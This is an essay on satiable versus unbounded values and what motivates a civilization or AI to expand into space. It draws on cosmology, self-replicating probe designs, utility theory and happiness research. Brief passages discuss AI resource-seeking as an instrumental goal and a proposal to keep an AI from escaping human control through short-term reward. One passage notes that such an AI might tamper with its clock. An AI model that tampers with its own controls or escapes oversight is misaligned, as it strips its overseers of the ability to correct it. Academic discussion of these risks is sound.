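# Satiable and Unbounded Values and the Motive for Cosmic Expansion

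## What the question is and how much there is to claim

Cosmic expansion is the spread of a civilization, or of an AI pursuing its own goals, to other solar systems and eventually other galaxies. Physics limits how far they could spread, but whether they would try depends on what they value.

Suppose two civilizations have the same technology and the same head start. The first wants long, comfortable lives for a fixed population, and a few solar systems can supply everything its members want. The second wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are, so it values a star at the far edge of its reach as much as the nearest one. The second has an obvious reason to send ships everywhere. Would the first leave the rest of the universe alone?

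Another galaxy would add almost nothing to what the first civilization cares about, but a civilization with modest wants might still take one as insurance, or to keep the second civilization from having it. "Leaving alone" could also mean either not going to a galaxy or not using its resources. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg 2013) describes probes that would sit unobtrusively in distant galaxies, using nothing, and act only to stop others from settling there. A civilization could therefore go everywhere and consume very little.

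### Kinds of value

A value function is a rule that gives each outcome a number. An agent is anything that acts on goals, such as a person, a civilization or an AI, and it prefers outcomes with higher numbers. When outcomes are uncertain, it prefers the gamble with the higher expected number, which is the average of the possible outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. Resources are the matter and energy an agent controls, measured here in solar systems and galaxies. The agent's motive to expand depends on how the number grows as its resources grow.

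Values are linear when twice the resources, equally well used, are worth twice as much at any scale. The second civilization has linear values because its billionth galaxy can hold as many happy lives as its first. With diminishing returns, each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before, but the additions may never run out. For example, a society of scholars might value every discovery equally and always have another to make, but each discovery takes ten times the resources of the last. The society gains less and less from each unit of resources, but it can always use more.

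Bounded values have a ceiling that no amount of resources can exceed. Satiable values can be fully or almost fully satisfied with a modest amount of resources. Bounded values are not always satiable. A society that only wants to visit every reachable galaxy has bounded values, because it cannot do better than visiting them all, but it has to go everywhere to reach that ceiling. A civilization with satiable values might reach or nearly reach its ceiling after a few solar systems. So we can infer little about expansion from a ceiling unless we also know how many resources the agent needs to come close to it.

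This concerns final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it serves another goal. A hermit who wants only peace and quiet may still buy the land around his hut, and he will buy more of it the more he fears his neighbours.

### How much is within reach

The Sun alone gives off about thirty trillion times as much power as humanity controls. *The Edges of Our Universe*, by the philosopher Ord (2021), gives the figures as about 4 × 10^26 watts for the Sun and about 12 trillion watts for humanity. The Milky Way has some 250 billion stars.

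The reachable universe lies beyond it and consists of the galaxies that a mission leaving now could still get to despite the expansion of space. Ord estimates that there are about 20 billion of these galaxies, containing between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Dividing the low figure equally among ten billion people would give each person a hundred billion stars. If the first civilization were content with five solar systems, it would use at most one star in every 2 × 10^20.

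This is less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe, and the rest are already out of reach. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies of its Local Group, but the space between such groups is expanding at an accelerating rate. A signal sent today can never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away, because the remaining distance will grow faster than light can close it.

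Each year of waiting pulls that limit in by about one light year and puts roughly three more galaxies permanently out of reach. That is about one part in five billion of the total, and Ord concludes that there is little cause to rush. Even a civilization that wanted everything should accept a year's delay if it improved the chance of success by more than that fraction. It would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies by waiting a million years, about 20% by waiting a billion, and about 80% by waiting ten billion. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would remain. The first civilization can wait far longer than the second without regret, but if it later wants the galaxies it gave up by waiting, it will no longer be able to reach them.

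The figure of 20 billion also assumes travel at very nearly the speed of light. The reachable volume scales with the cube of speed, so at a steady tenth of light speed a civilization could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, or about 20 million. Holding a steady speed requires accelerating again along the way, because the expansion of space gradually slows anything that coasts. Sandberg (2018) reports in *Space races* that a probe starting at half the speed of light gets 86% farther if it stops every billion years to speed up again, which increases the reachable volume more than sixfold.

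These numbers assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the density of dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, never changes. A catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding white dwarfs suggests that dark energy varies over time, according to Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of a major galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model either. A large mapping project had strengthened the case for change, but a newer result moved part of the evidence back toward a constant density, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026).

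How much this matters depends on whether the acceleration continues. If it does, then on Ord's analysis a different kind of dark energy leaves the picture roughly unchanged, and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If it stops, that limit may disappear, and *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling 2026) mentions a remote possibility that the universe eventually collapses. For now the expansion is still accelerating, according to *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea 2026). The exact count of 20 billion is therefore less certain than the claim that there is a limit and that it is enormous.

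### What it would cost to start

Sending a full colonial fleet to billions of galaxies would take far too many resources, so Armstrong and Sandberg propose sending small self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. They argue that such probes are feasible by assuming that people will eventually be able to do deliberately whatever already happens in nature, and to automate any task they can perform. An acorn, for example, is a natural replicator that weighs about a gram and grows into an oak, which makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg settle on 30 grams for the self-copying part of their probe, including its computer and manipulator arms. As a cautious upper limit, they repeat the calculations for 500 tons, the mass of a replicator that Robert Freitas designed in 1980 with far more conservative technology.

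The energy comes from the Sun. Machines begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to dig up the planet and launch the material into orbit, where it becomes mirrors and collectors. These send back more power, which speeds up the digging, so Mercury is gone in about 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The finished swarm of collectors then powers fixed launchers, such as very long electromagnetic guns, which accelerate the probes so that they need to carry fuel only for braking.

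Each probe flies straight to its own galaxy instead of hopping from star to star. On arrival it lands on an asteroid or planet, builds collectors and launchers of its own, and sends copies to the stars around it. Two or three generations of copies are enough to cover nearly every star.

A probe that brakes with nuclear fusion weighs 15 tons at launch, nearly all of it fuel, and needs about 9 × 10^20 joules to reach 80% of the speed of light. At that speed 762 million galaxies are in range, and sending two probes to each, in case one hits something, takes about 1.4 × 10^30 joules. If collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power and launchers waste half of that, the Sun supplies this energy in six hours, which is where the paper gets its title. The results for the other designs are below.

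| Braking method | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in range | Solar output needed, 30-gram replicator | Solar output needed, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None (the expansion of space slows the probe) | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

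Armstrong and Sandberg's largest count is about a fifth of Ord's. Most of the gap arises because they include only bright galaxies and because their probes coast after a single launch, so they can't travel as far as light could.

Armstrong and Sandberg say the weakest points of their design are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade, and the number of probes needed for one to get through rises exponentially with the density of such specks. They calculate that about 31 probes per galaxy would be enough, and plan for 40. With ten times the dust, the same formula gives hundreds of trillions. Dust is much less of a problem for slower probes, but Armstrong and Sandberg concede that a tenfold error could make it hard to leave the Local Group at all. Sandberg later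 described the design as an existence proof, which seems the right way to read it. It is meant to show that settlement on this scale is physically possible, not to predict exactly how it would happen.

The margin for error on energy, at least, is huge. Using the 500-ton replicator instead of the 30-gram one multiplies the energy needed with fusion propulsion by about 17 million, but the total is still only about 1% of what the Sun emits in a million years. Unless something rules out such probes altogether, energy needs will not stop a spacefaring civilization from expanding, so its motives matter more than its means.

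This makes the first civilization harder to predict. When launching takes so few resources, even a slight reason to go is enough, so modest wants keep a civilization at home only if it has almost no reason to go or some reason to stay. It may well have a reason to stay. Ord points out that the values of distant settlements could drift until the settlements no longer serve their founders' aims, and a civilization that is content with what it has might not want to fill space with societies that don't share its values.

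### Who asks, and why

Armstrong and Sandberg came to the subject through the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no sign of alien civilizations when they seem to have had so many places and so much time to arise. If advanced civilizations typically want little, that might be part of the explanation.

People who try to plan for the very long term have a different reason to care. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) compares making humanity likelier to survive this century with making the future better if it does. His illustration assumes that the chance of survival is 80% and that a surviving future would on average be a tenth as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would then gain 2% of the value of that best future, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%. The comparison depends heavily on the assumed tenth, which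 depends in part on what extra galaxies are worth. A flourishing society around one star may already achieve most of the best future's value if value is satiable, but only a tiny fraction of it if value is linear. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research group Forethought, likewise considers a possible upper bound on moral value when it discusses how far reducing existential risk should take priority over everything else.

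In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, we can't infer from a very capable AI's intelligence alone whether it would be content with few resources or always want more. Bostrom calls these two kinds of values resource-satiable and resource-insatiable. Insatiable values include more than linear ones, since the scholars, whose discoveries take ever more resources, never have enough either.

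Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. An AI whose only final goal was to keep one city comfortable would clearly have satiable values, but it might still seek a great deal of matter and energy to protect the city from every possible harm.

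## How diminishing returns change the demand for stars

Three simple value functions show how differently agents can value the same stars. Let R be the number of solar systems an agent controls and v the value it places on them.

- v = R is linear. Every system adds as much as the one before.
- v = ln(1 + R), where ln is the natural logarithm, has diminishing returns but no ceiling. Once R is large, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3. The scholars whose discoveries each take ten times the resources of the last have values of roughly this kind.
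- v = R/(R + 1) has a ceiling of 1, which it approaches but never reaches.

The table assumes that a galaxy holds 10^11 systems and the reachable universe holds 2 × 10^21. The second figure comes from *A Map of the Universe*, by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott and colleagues, which estimates how many stars our radio signals will ever pass. It is near the low end of Ord's range. The table shows the share of the maximum that an agent reaches at each scale. For the first two functions, the maximum is the value of the whole reachable universe, and for the third it is the ceiling.

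| Resources | v = R | v = ln(1 + R) | v = R/(R + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solar system | 5 × 10^-22 | 1.4% | 50% |
| One galaxy | 5 × 10^-11 | 52% | all but 10^-11 |
| Reachable universe | 100% | 100% | all but 5 × 10^-22 |

A linear agent that owns a galaxy still has almost everything to gain. A logarithmic agent with a galaxy has made about half of its possible gains, because going from one star system to a galaxy takes eleven tenfold increases and going from a galaxy to the whole reachable universe takes about ten more. The bounded agent got half of all possible value from its first system, and everything beyond its own galaxy would add one part in a hundred billion of all possible value.

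Real values would be less smooth than this. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse point out that even someone who adds up wellbeing may value a second planet more or less than the first, for instance because larger societies gain from trade and specialization. They expect such effects to even out at large scales, where one region of space is much like another.

### Moving the ceiling

The last column depends on the arbitrary assumption that one solar system takes the agent halfway to its ceiling. Replacing the 1 with a number k gives v = R/(R + k), where k is the number of systems needed to get halfway. The shares of the ceiling change as follows.

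| Systems needed to get halfway (k) | One system | One galaxy | Reachable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | all but 10^-11 | all but 5 × 10^-22 |
| 10^11 | 10^-11 | 50% | all but 5 × 10^-11 |
| 2 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^-22 | 5 × 10^-11 | 50% |
| 10^30 | 10^-30 | 10^-19 | 2 × 10^-9 |

An agent with k at 10^30 has bounded values but would still want galaxies just as a linear agent does. The last system in the reachable universe is worth only about four billionths less to the agent than the first.

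A low ceiling can have the same result if it applies to the universe as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and may well contain a vast number of other civilizations. If the value they create counts toward the ceiling, then one civilization's contribution is a tiny step along the curve, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a short distance. So a ceiling makes an agent content with a few star systems only if it is low and applies to what the agent itself adds.

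Galaxies could have diminishing returns even for an agent that wants far more than they can supply. Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, imagined an AI that values copies of a particular genome, up to n copies. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough. If n is about as many copies as the universe could hold, the AI wants the whole universe. But if n is vastly larger, and the AI sees one chance in 10^20 that unknown physics would let it make 10^200 copies, that chance outweighs everything it could do by ordinary means, so it would spend its resources on physics experiments. A thousand times as many galaxies wouldn't necessarily make a breakthrough a thousand times more likely.

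### Constant elasticity

Economists usually describe diminishing returns with a single family of functions. In the form used by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the value of consuming an amount c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ) if γ is not 1, and u(c) = ū + ln c if γ = 1.

Here ū is a constant and γ (gamma) is the elasticity, which measures how fast returns diminish. If consumption, c, rises by 1%, the value of one more unit falls by about γ%. *CRRA-utility* (2013), a course note from the University of Oslo, gives the value of one more unit as c^(−γ). This is positive however large c becomes, so more consumption is always at least slightly better.

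Utility u has a ceiling only when the elasticity γ is greater than 1. The exponent 1 − γ is then negative, so the second term is a negative number that shrinks toward zero as c grows, and u rises toward ū without passing it. As Jones notes, even infinite consumption would then be worth only ū. If γ is less than 1, the exponent is positive and u grows without limit. The logarithm also grows without limit, though very slowly.

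The three functions from the first table belong to this family. If c = R + 1, and ū is set so that having nothing is worth zero, an elasticity of 0 gives v = R, 1 gives v = ln(1 + R), and 2 gives v = R/(R + 1).

Values are bounded when the elasticity is above 1, but an agent with an elasticity of 1.01 would want stars almost exactly as much as one with an elasticity of 0.99, whose values are unbounded. For elasticities above 1, getting to 99% of the ceiling takes about 100^(1/(γ − 1)) systems, where γ is the elasticity. That is 9 systems at an elasticity of 3, 99 at 2, and about 10,000 at 1.5. At 1.1 it is 10^20, or a twentieth of the reachable universe, and at 1.01 it is 10^200, far more than the reachable universe contains. The whole reachable universe would take an agent with an elasticity of 1.01 only 39% of the way to its ceiling.

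This is awkward because human values may fall close to the line between satiable and unbounded. *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* argues that any elasticity outside the range from 0.75 to 1.15 implies choices that hardly anyone would make. At the top of that range, reaching 99% of the ceiling would take about 200 galaxies. But the argument depends on realistic levels of personal wealth, and people's choices about money may be a very poor guide to how they would value galaxies.

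Other bounded functions level off much faster. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems so that extra resources matter less and less to them, recommends v = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is wealth in dollars and α sets how fast the curve flattens. With the α it uses as its main example, an AI with $500 is already 99.3% of the way to the ceiling. If w counted solar systems instead and α were 1, one system would give 63% of the maximum value and ten would give 99.995%. After one galaxy, the remaining gap would still be above zero, but written as a decimal it would start with about 43 billion zeros.

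### When an agent stops

An agent should keep expanding as long as the value gained exceeds the value given up, measured by its own value function. Jones applies a similar rule to a dangerous but productive AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. If the elasticity is 1, people should run it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and gives them a one in three chance of extinction. If the elasticity is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, which makes them 57% richer and gives them a 4% chance of extinction. As people get richer, they gain less from further growth and have more to lose.

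An agent with v = R/(R + 1) and a galaxy of its own may still have reason to expand, even though all the other galaxies together would add only 10^-11 to its value, because reaching them may take very little energy. Launching all of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-braked probes would use only about one part in seven trillion of the energy that the Sun will give off over the next five billion years. For an agent with 10^11 systems, losing that much energy would lower its value by about 10^-35, which is some 10^24 times smaller than the gain.

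Diminishing returns alone don't stop an agent from expanding into space. If an agent has so much that another galaxy is worth almost nothing to it, the energy for the trip is worth almost nothing to it too. Any agent that always prefers more to less will give up a little to be sure of getting a lot, however sharply its returns diminish.

A drawback that doesn't shrink as the agent gets richer can stop it from expanding further. Each new settlement might take up the attention of the agent's members or spread a culture they dislike. All three functions start with the same slope, so we can measure such a drawback as a fraction of that slope, which is the value per system of the first small piece acquired. Suppose the drawback of each additional system is a millionth of the initial slope. The linear agent still takes every system it can reach, while the logarithmic agent stops at about a million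 and the bounded agent at 999. The bounded agent would take the whole reachable universe only if the fraction were below 2.5 × 10^-43.

Diminishing returns also reduce the risk an agent will accept in order to expand. Suppose an agent has one galaxy and can double its holdings, but the attempt might destroy everything it has. A linear agent would accept a risk of up to 50%, and a logarithmic agent up to 2.7%. The bounded agent would refuse if the risk were greater than one in 200 billion, and it is hard to imagine any civilization being that sure an expedition was safe.

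### Small gain, indifference and aversion

All of these bounded agents would still like another galaxy a little. Other agents with modest wants might not care at all, or might dislike the idea. All three kinds could look the same from outside while they stayed at home. We could tell them apart by offering each one a galaxy it could have without giving anything up or taking any risk.

An agent that sees a small gain in having a galaxy would take it. An indifferent agent's value function becomes completely flat at some point. For example, an agent that wanted exactly five solar systems would have no reason to accept or refuse the galaxy, so the slightest drawback or side benefit would decide whether it expanded.

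An averse agent would refuse more stars because, beyond a certain amount, having more is worse by its own values. Its members might think that wild places should stay wild, or fear what their distant descendants would become. It would still refuse if probes required fewer resources. An agent that objects only to spreading itself will stay where it is, but one that wants the rest of space to remain empty may have to go out and guard it.

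### What impatience does

Galaxies also take a very long time to reach. According to Ord, getting to half of the reachable ones would take 30 billion years, even at the speed of light. An agent that cares less about later value may therefore lose interest in galaxies even if its values are linear.

Suppose a civilization spreads in all directions at a constant speed, and each settled region produces value every year in proportion to its size. After t years the settled volume is proportional to t^3, and so is the value produced that year. If the agent discounts the future at a rate d, it multiplies that value by e^(−dt). The discounted flow is proportional to

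t^3 × e^(−dt).

If t is time in years and d is the annual discount rate, the discounted flow of value changes at a rate proportional to t^2 × e^(−dt) × (3 − dt), which is zero when t = 3/d. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the flow peaks after 300 years and then declines, because the discount grows exponentially while the volume reached grows only as the cube of time. Only about 1% of the total discounted value comes after the first thousand years. A ship travelling at the speed of light for a thousand years would still be deep inside the Milky Way.

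The agent's speed affects how far it has settled when the flow peaks, but not when the peak comes. At a tenth of the speed of light, it would have settled only the nearest 30 light years by then. For more patient agents, the peak comes earlier than it would if stars were spread evenly through space, because the Milky Way is a thin disc and the number of stars within reach eventually grows more like t^2 than t^3. The peak would come as late as 30 billion years only if the discount rate were around one part in ten billion a year, and this figure is rough because the expansion of space slows the growth in the volume within reach.

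An impatient linear agent would still hurry to settle the nearest stars, because it loses 1% of everything it hopes to gain with a year's delay. A patient linear agent loses almost nothing from the same delay. Salamon considered keeping an AI from escaping human control by making it care so much about the next second's reward that it never plans further ahead. But she noted that such an AI might tamper with its clock.

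The same formula describes a perfectly patient agent that faces a constant 1% yearly risk of losing everything. This agent has more reason to look far ahead if it is unsure of the risk, because the total discounted value is proportional to 1/d^4. Suppose it is 99% confident that the risk is 1% a year but thinks there is a 1% chance that the risk is only 0.01%. As long as the t^3 growth continues, the unlikely case contributes about a million times as much expected value as the likely one.

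Impatience can keep an agent at home where diminishing returns could not. The agent spends energy on the launch now and gets the galaxy much later, so discounting reduces the value of the galaxy but not of the energy spent. Launching takes so little energy, though, that the discount has to be fairly steep to keep the agent at home. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, and at 80% of the speed of light the trip takes some three million years. Using Armstrong and Sandberg's energy estimates, and with the launchers already built, a linear agent would find the trip worthwhile if it discounted the future by less than about 0.002% a year. At 1% a year, it wouldn't spend even a microsecond of the Sun's output on the trip.

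## Evidence on whether human wants are satiable

The value functions so far have been hypothetical. Psychologists and economists have studied what people actually want mainly by asking them how much would be enough and by comparing people who already have different amounts.

Many economics textbooks assume that human wants are unlimited. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain quotes one, co-written by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, that attributes scarcity to "unlimited wants in a world of limited resources". Formal models usually need only the weaker assumption that people prefer more to less, however slightly. Even the bounded agent with v = R/(R + 1) fits that assumption. Economists may not mean the stronger version literally. When Bain, a psychologist, submitted evidence against it to a journal, the editor replied that very few economists seriously believe in "literal non-satiation".

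Keynes, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because meeting them makes them feel superior to others. He supposed that people might be eight times better off in a hundred years. Barring major wars and a large rise in population, he expected them to satisfy their absolute needs so fully that they would rather put their energy into something other than making money. He thought the desire for superiority might never be satisfied, because it rises with the general standard of living.

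### How much people say they want

*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) reports a survey of about 8,000 people in 33 countries. Bain and his colleagues asked people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and then choose a lottery to enter. The prizes started at $10,000 and rose tenfold at a time to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Every lottery offered the same chance of winning, so people gave up nothing by choosing a bigger prize.

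Between 8% and 39% of people chose the top prize, depending on the country. In India and Russia, most people chose $1 million or less. In 86% of the countries, most people would have been content with about $10 million, according to CORDIS's *So you want to be very rich?*, but most Americans wanted about $100 million or more.

This is close to offering someone a free galaxy. A person who chose $10 million turned down ten thousand times as much money at the same odds. Taken literally, that means they saw no gain in the extra money or thought it would make their life worse. Some may well have dreaded the attention that comes with a huge fortune. But others were probably estimating what the life they had pictured would cost, and might have accepted the rest if someone had handed it to them. Choosing the top prize is also hard to interpret, because we would expect it both from someone with unlimited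 wants and from someone who wants $20 billion and doesn't mind having some left over.

*How much is enough in a perfect world?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) reports two surveys, the larger covering 27 countries, in which about 8,000 people chose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. The averages were mostly between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third of people chose the maximum for health, but fewer than a tenth chose it for happiness.

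The happiness result is weaker evidence of satiation than it looks, because the top of that scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". Someone who wants to be able to grieve for a friend would choose a lower number, however much happiness they wanted in total.

The questions about intelligence and lifespan set no upper limit on answers. In the first survey, the average ideal IQ was about 123, where 100 is the population average. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and 120 years with a pill that guaranteed eternal youth. The median with the pill was 100 years in countries with mainly Buddhist, Confucian, Hindu, Jain or Taoist traditions and 150 years in the others. So most people set a limit only modestly above what they could already expect. But 29% wanted to live forever, which no fixed stock of energy could sustain.

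### Income and happiness

What people say about an imaginary life might not match how they would feel living it, so many researchers have instead compared the happiness of people with different incomes. In 2010, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to a daily survey of Americans. They found that happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off.

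*Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* (Jebb et al., 2018) found similar limits in a sample of 1.7 million people worldwide. People's day-to-day feelings stopped improving with income at $60,000 to $75,000, and their overall judgment of their lives at $95,000. These limits were higher in richer regions. This suggests that people's idea of enough depends partly on what those around them have, because we might expect the limit to be about the same everywhere if money stopped mattering once people had met some fixed set of needs.

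Other studies found no limit. *Subjective Well‐Being and Income* (2013) compared rich and poor countries, and rich and poor people within countries, and found that wellbeing rose roughly with the logarithm of income. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found the same pattern in more than 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans. Their phones prompted them at random moments to rate how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". The slope of wellbeing against the logarithm of income was nearly the same for incomes up to $80,000 (0.109) as for those above (0.110).

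Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) concluded that the older survey had mostly measured unhappiness. It had asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt enjoyment for much of the previous day. People with high incomes gave the happy answer 89% of the time, so the survey could hardly distinguish content people from delighted ones. The three researchers guessed that the plateau was real but applied only to an unhappy minority.

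To test this, they used Killingsworth's data to compare people at the same rank of happiness within each income group. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope was 1.90 below $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope barely changed, and among the happiest people it got steeper above $100,000. Averaging everyone together had hidden these differences. Killingsworth and colleagues suggested that more money does little to relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as heartbreak and depression.

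The plateau may not exist even for the unhappy minority. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that the joint analysis had taken the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data, and had allowed happiness to jump at that point. When he estimated the curve's shape from the data, a bend did not fit clearly better than a straight line, and any levelling off came only above $200,000, where there were few people to study. So there is fairly strong evidence against a general plateau near $75,000, but only weak evidence that unhappy people have one.

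### What a logarithmic slope means

If happiness rises with the logarithm of income, going from $50,000 to $100,000 adds as much happiness as going from $500,000 to $1 million, although the second raise is ten times as large. Macmillan Learning's *Can Money Buy Happiness?* points out that the same data plotted in ordinary dollars form a curve that keeps rising but gets flatter.

The gains are also small. In Killingsworth's data, median happiness at a household income of $250,000 was only about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, than at $15,000. If each doubling of income kept adding the same number of points, another 30 points would take an income of more than $5 trillion a year. Reported happiness can't rise forever on a scale that stops at 100, so at some income it must level off, or people must start using the scale differently. The data don't show where that would happen.

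These findings also don't show that money causes happiness, since happier people may earn more. Studies of lottery winners help with this problem because winning is a matter of luck. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) describes one in which 22 people who had won about $480,000 on average were no happier than their neighbours. In another, 137 people who had won about $200,000 on average were slightly better off psychologically two years later. These samples are small, but they suggest that money has at most a modest effect at this scale. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, which followed 33 European countries over time, found that people's everyday feelings tended to improve as their country got richer, though it doesn't claim to establish the cause.

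Killingsworth later compared his participants with two groups of very wealthy people from earlier studies. BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024) reported that, on a 7-point scale of life satisfaction, people earning about $15,000 averaged just above 4, people earning about $100,000 averaged 4.6, and the wealthy averaged between 5.5 and 6. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?*, the gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people with middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between people with middle and low incomes.

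The comparison combines surveys that recruited different people in different ways, so it is less convincing than the size of the gap suggests. Donnelly and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires in 17 countries. In their first sample, average life satisfaction varied only between 5.79 and 5.97 across wealth groups from $1.5 million to more than $15 million. If wealth explained the whole jump from ordinary earners to millionaires, we would expect a clearer difference between someone with $2 million and someone with $15 million. Some of the jump may reflect differences in who becomes a millionaire and who agrees to answer surveys.

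### How close people are to the line

A logarithmic relationship corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1, which is the boundary between unbounded and bounded values, so a small error in the estimate could change which kind of values it implies.

Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated the elasticity in *The marginal utility of income* (2008) by fitting a curve to reported happiness in six surveys covering more than 50 countries. Their estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined figure of 1.26. These estimates assume that each step on the happiness scale is worth the same amount, but correcting for possible differences lowered the combined figure only to 1.24. In *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (2019), Ben Groom and David Maddison combined several methods, including evidence from taxes and insurance, and got about 1.5. But Killingsworth's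 straight line implies a figure close to 1, and the argument from risky choices in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* allows values from 0.75 to 1.15.

Most of these estimates are above 1, so they imply a ceiling on value. The resources needed to get near that ceiling vary enormously. Suppose a population of fixed size starts from what humanity consumes today, and its consumption grows in proportion to the power it controls. The table shows what this population would need to get 99% of the way from its present level of value to the ceiling.

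| Elasticity | Multiple of present consumption | Equivalent in Suns |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 3 ten-billionths |
| 1.26 | 49 million | 1.5 millionths |
| 1.15 | 2 × 10^13 | about two thirds |
| 1.1 | 10^20 | 3 million |
| 1.05 | 10^40 | more than the reachable universe contains |
| 1 or less | no ceiling | no ceiling |

If Layard, Mayraz and Nickell are right, a tiny fraction of one star would be almost as good as everything. The amount needed also depends on the starting point. At an elasticity of 1.15, an agent that starts with a whole solar system needs 200 galaxies, while this population needs less than one star because it starts with far less, so its early gains are worth much more.

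No survey of happiness can measure the elasticity precisely enough to tell 1.15 from 1.05, and the elasticity may change as people get richer. The estimates make it plausible that people's wants for themselves are satiable on a cosmic scale, but they can't prove it.

### Work, saving and new goods

What people do with more money is also evidence. Keynes thought a fifteen-hour working week might be enough to satisfy people's remaining urge to work. Incomes in Britain and the United States have since grown by roughly the four to eight times he expected, but full-time employees still typically work more than twice his fifteen hours. Whether by choice or necessity, people mostly took their gains as income rather than free time. Killingsworth found that people with higher incomes were more likely to say they had too little time.

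This is stronger evidence against Keynes's timetable than against the idea that wants are satiable. People may work long hours because they enjoy their jobs, fear losing them, or can't find an employer who offers a shorter week. An average income today may also still be well below the point of satiation. Even at an elasticity of 1.26, someone whose income had grown eightfold would have gone only about 42% of the way to the ceiling.

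The very rich are a better test because they could stop accumulating money, yet many keep adding to fortunes they will never spend. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000), the economist Christopher Carroll argued that saving for later consumption can't explain this. He suggested that the rich either want wealth for its own sake or get something else from holding it, such as power or status. If so, people may keep wanting more wealth even when they already have as much as they could enjoy spending.

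Donnelly and colleagues asked the millionaires in their second sample how much more wealth they would need to be happier. 37% said no increase would raise their happiness by one point on a 10-point scale, which could mean either that they had enough or that money was no longer the problem. Among those who thought more money would help and weren't already near the top of the scale, the most common answer for what it would take to reach a perfect 10 was ten times their current wealth. People with $1 million answered much like people with more than $10 million.

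These answers came from different people at a single point in time, so they don't show whether one person would always want ten times what they have and therefore never have enough. We don't know whether someone with $1 million who got to $10 million would ask for $100 million, or whether people who were content with less had stopped trying to get richer.

Human wants might keep growing partly because new things to want keep appearing. Nobody in 1930 could want a smartphone or a heart transplant. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that wants grow as fast as incomes. He used American surveys from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods they had and which they wanted. The list included a second car, a vacation home and travel. As incomes rose, people still wanted about two more of these goods than they had.

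Bain and Bongiorno, in *Are people’s economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the same surveys and came to a different conclusion. They argued that Easterlin had used selected parts of the data, and that in the full set of 11,865 people, those with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and many had none. Only about half the respondents wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average.

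The reanalysis weakens Easterlin's evidence, but a fixed list of ten goods is a poor test of whether wants have a limit. Anyone rich enough will eventually own everything on the list, even if they still want other things. The question about wanting a lot of money avoids this problem because money can buy goods that aren't on the list, though people can still only want it for things they can imagine.

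New goods also don't have to use more resources. A better medicine or a new kind of music might add a lot to people's lives without requiring the resources of another star. So a civilization could keep inventing things to want for a very long time without wanting to expand, unless those things tended to require more and more matter and energy.

### Status

In Keynes's forecast, the desire for superiority most clearly points toward unlimited demand. If my neighbour and I each want the bigger house, no amount of building will satisfy us both.

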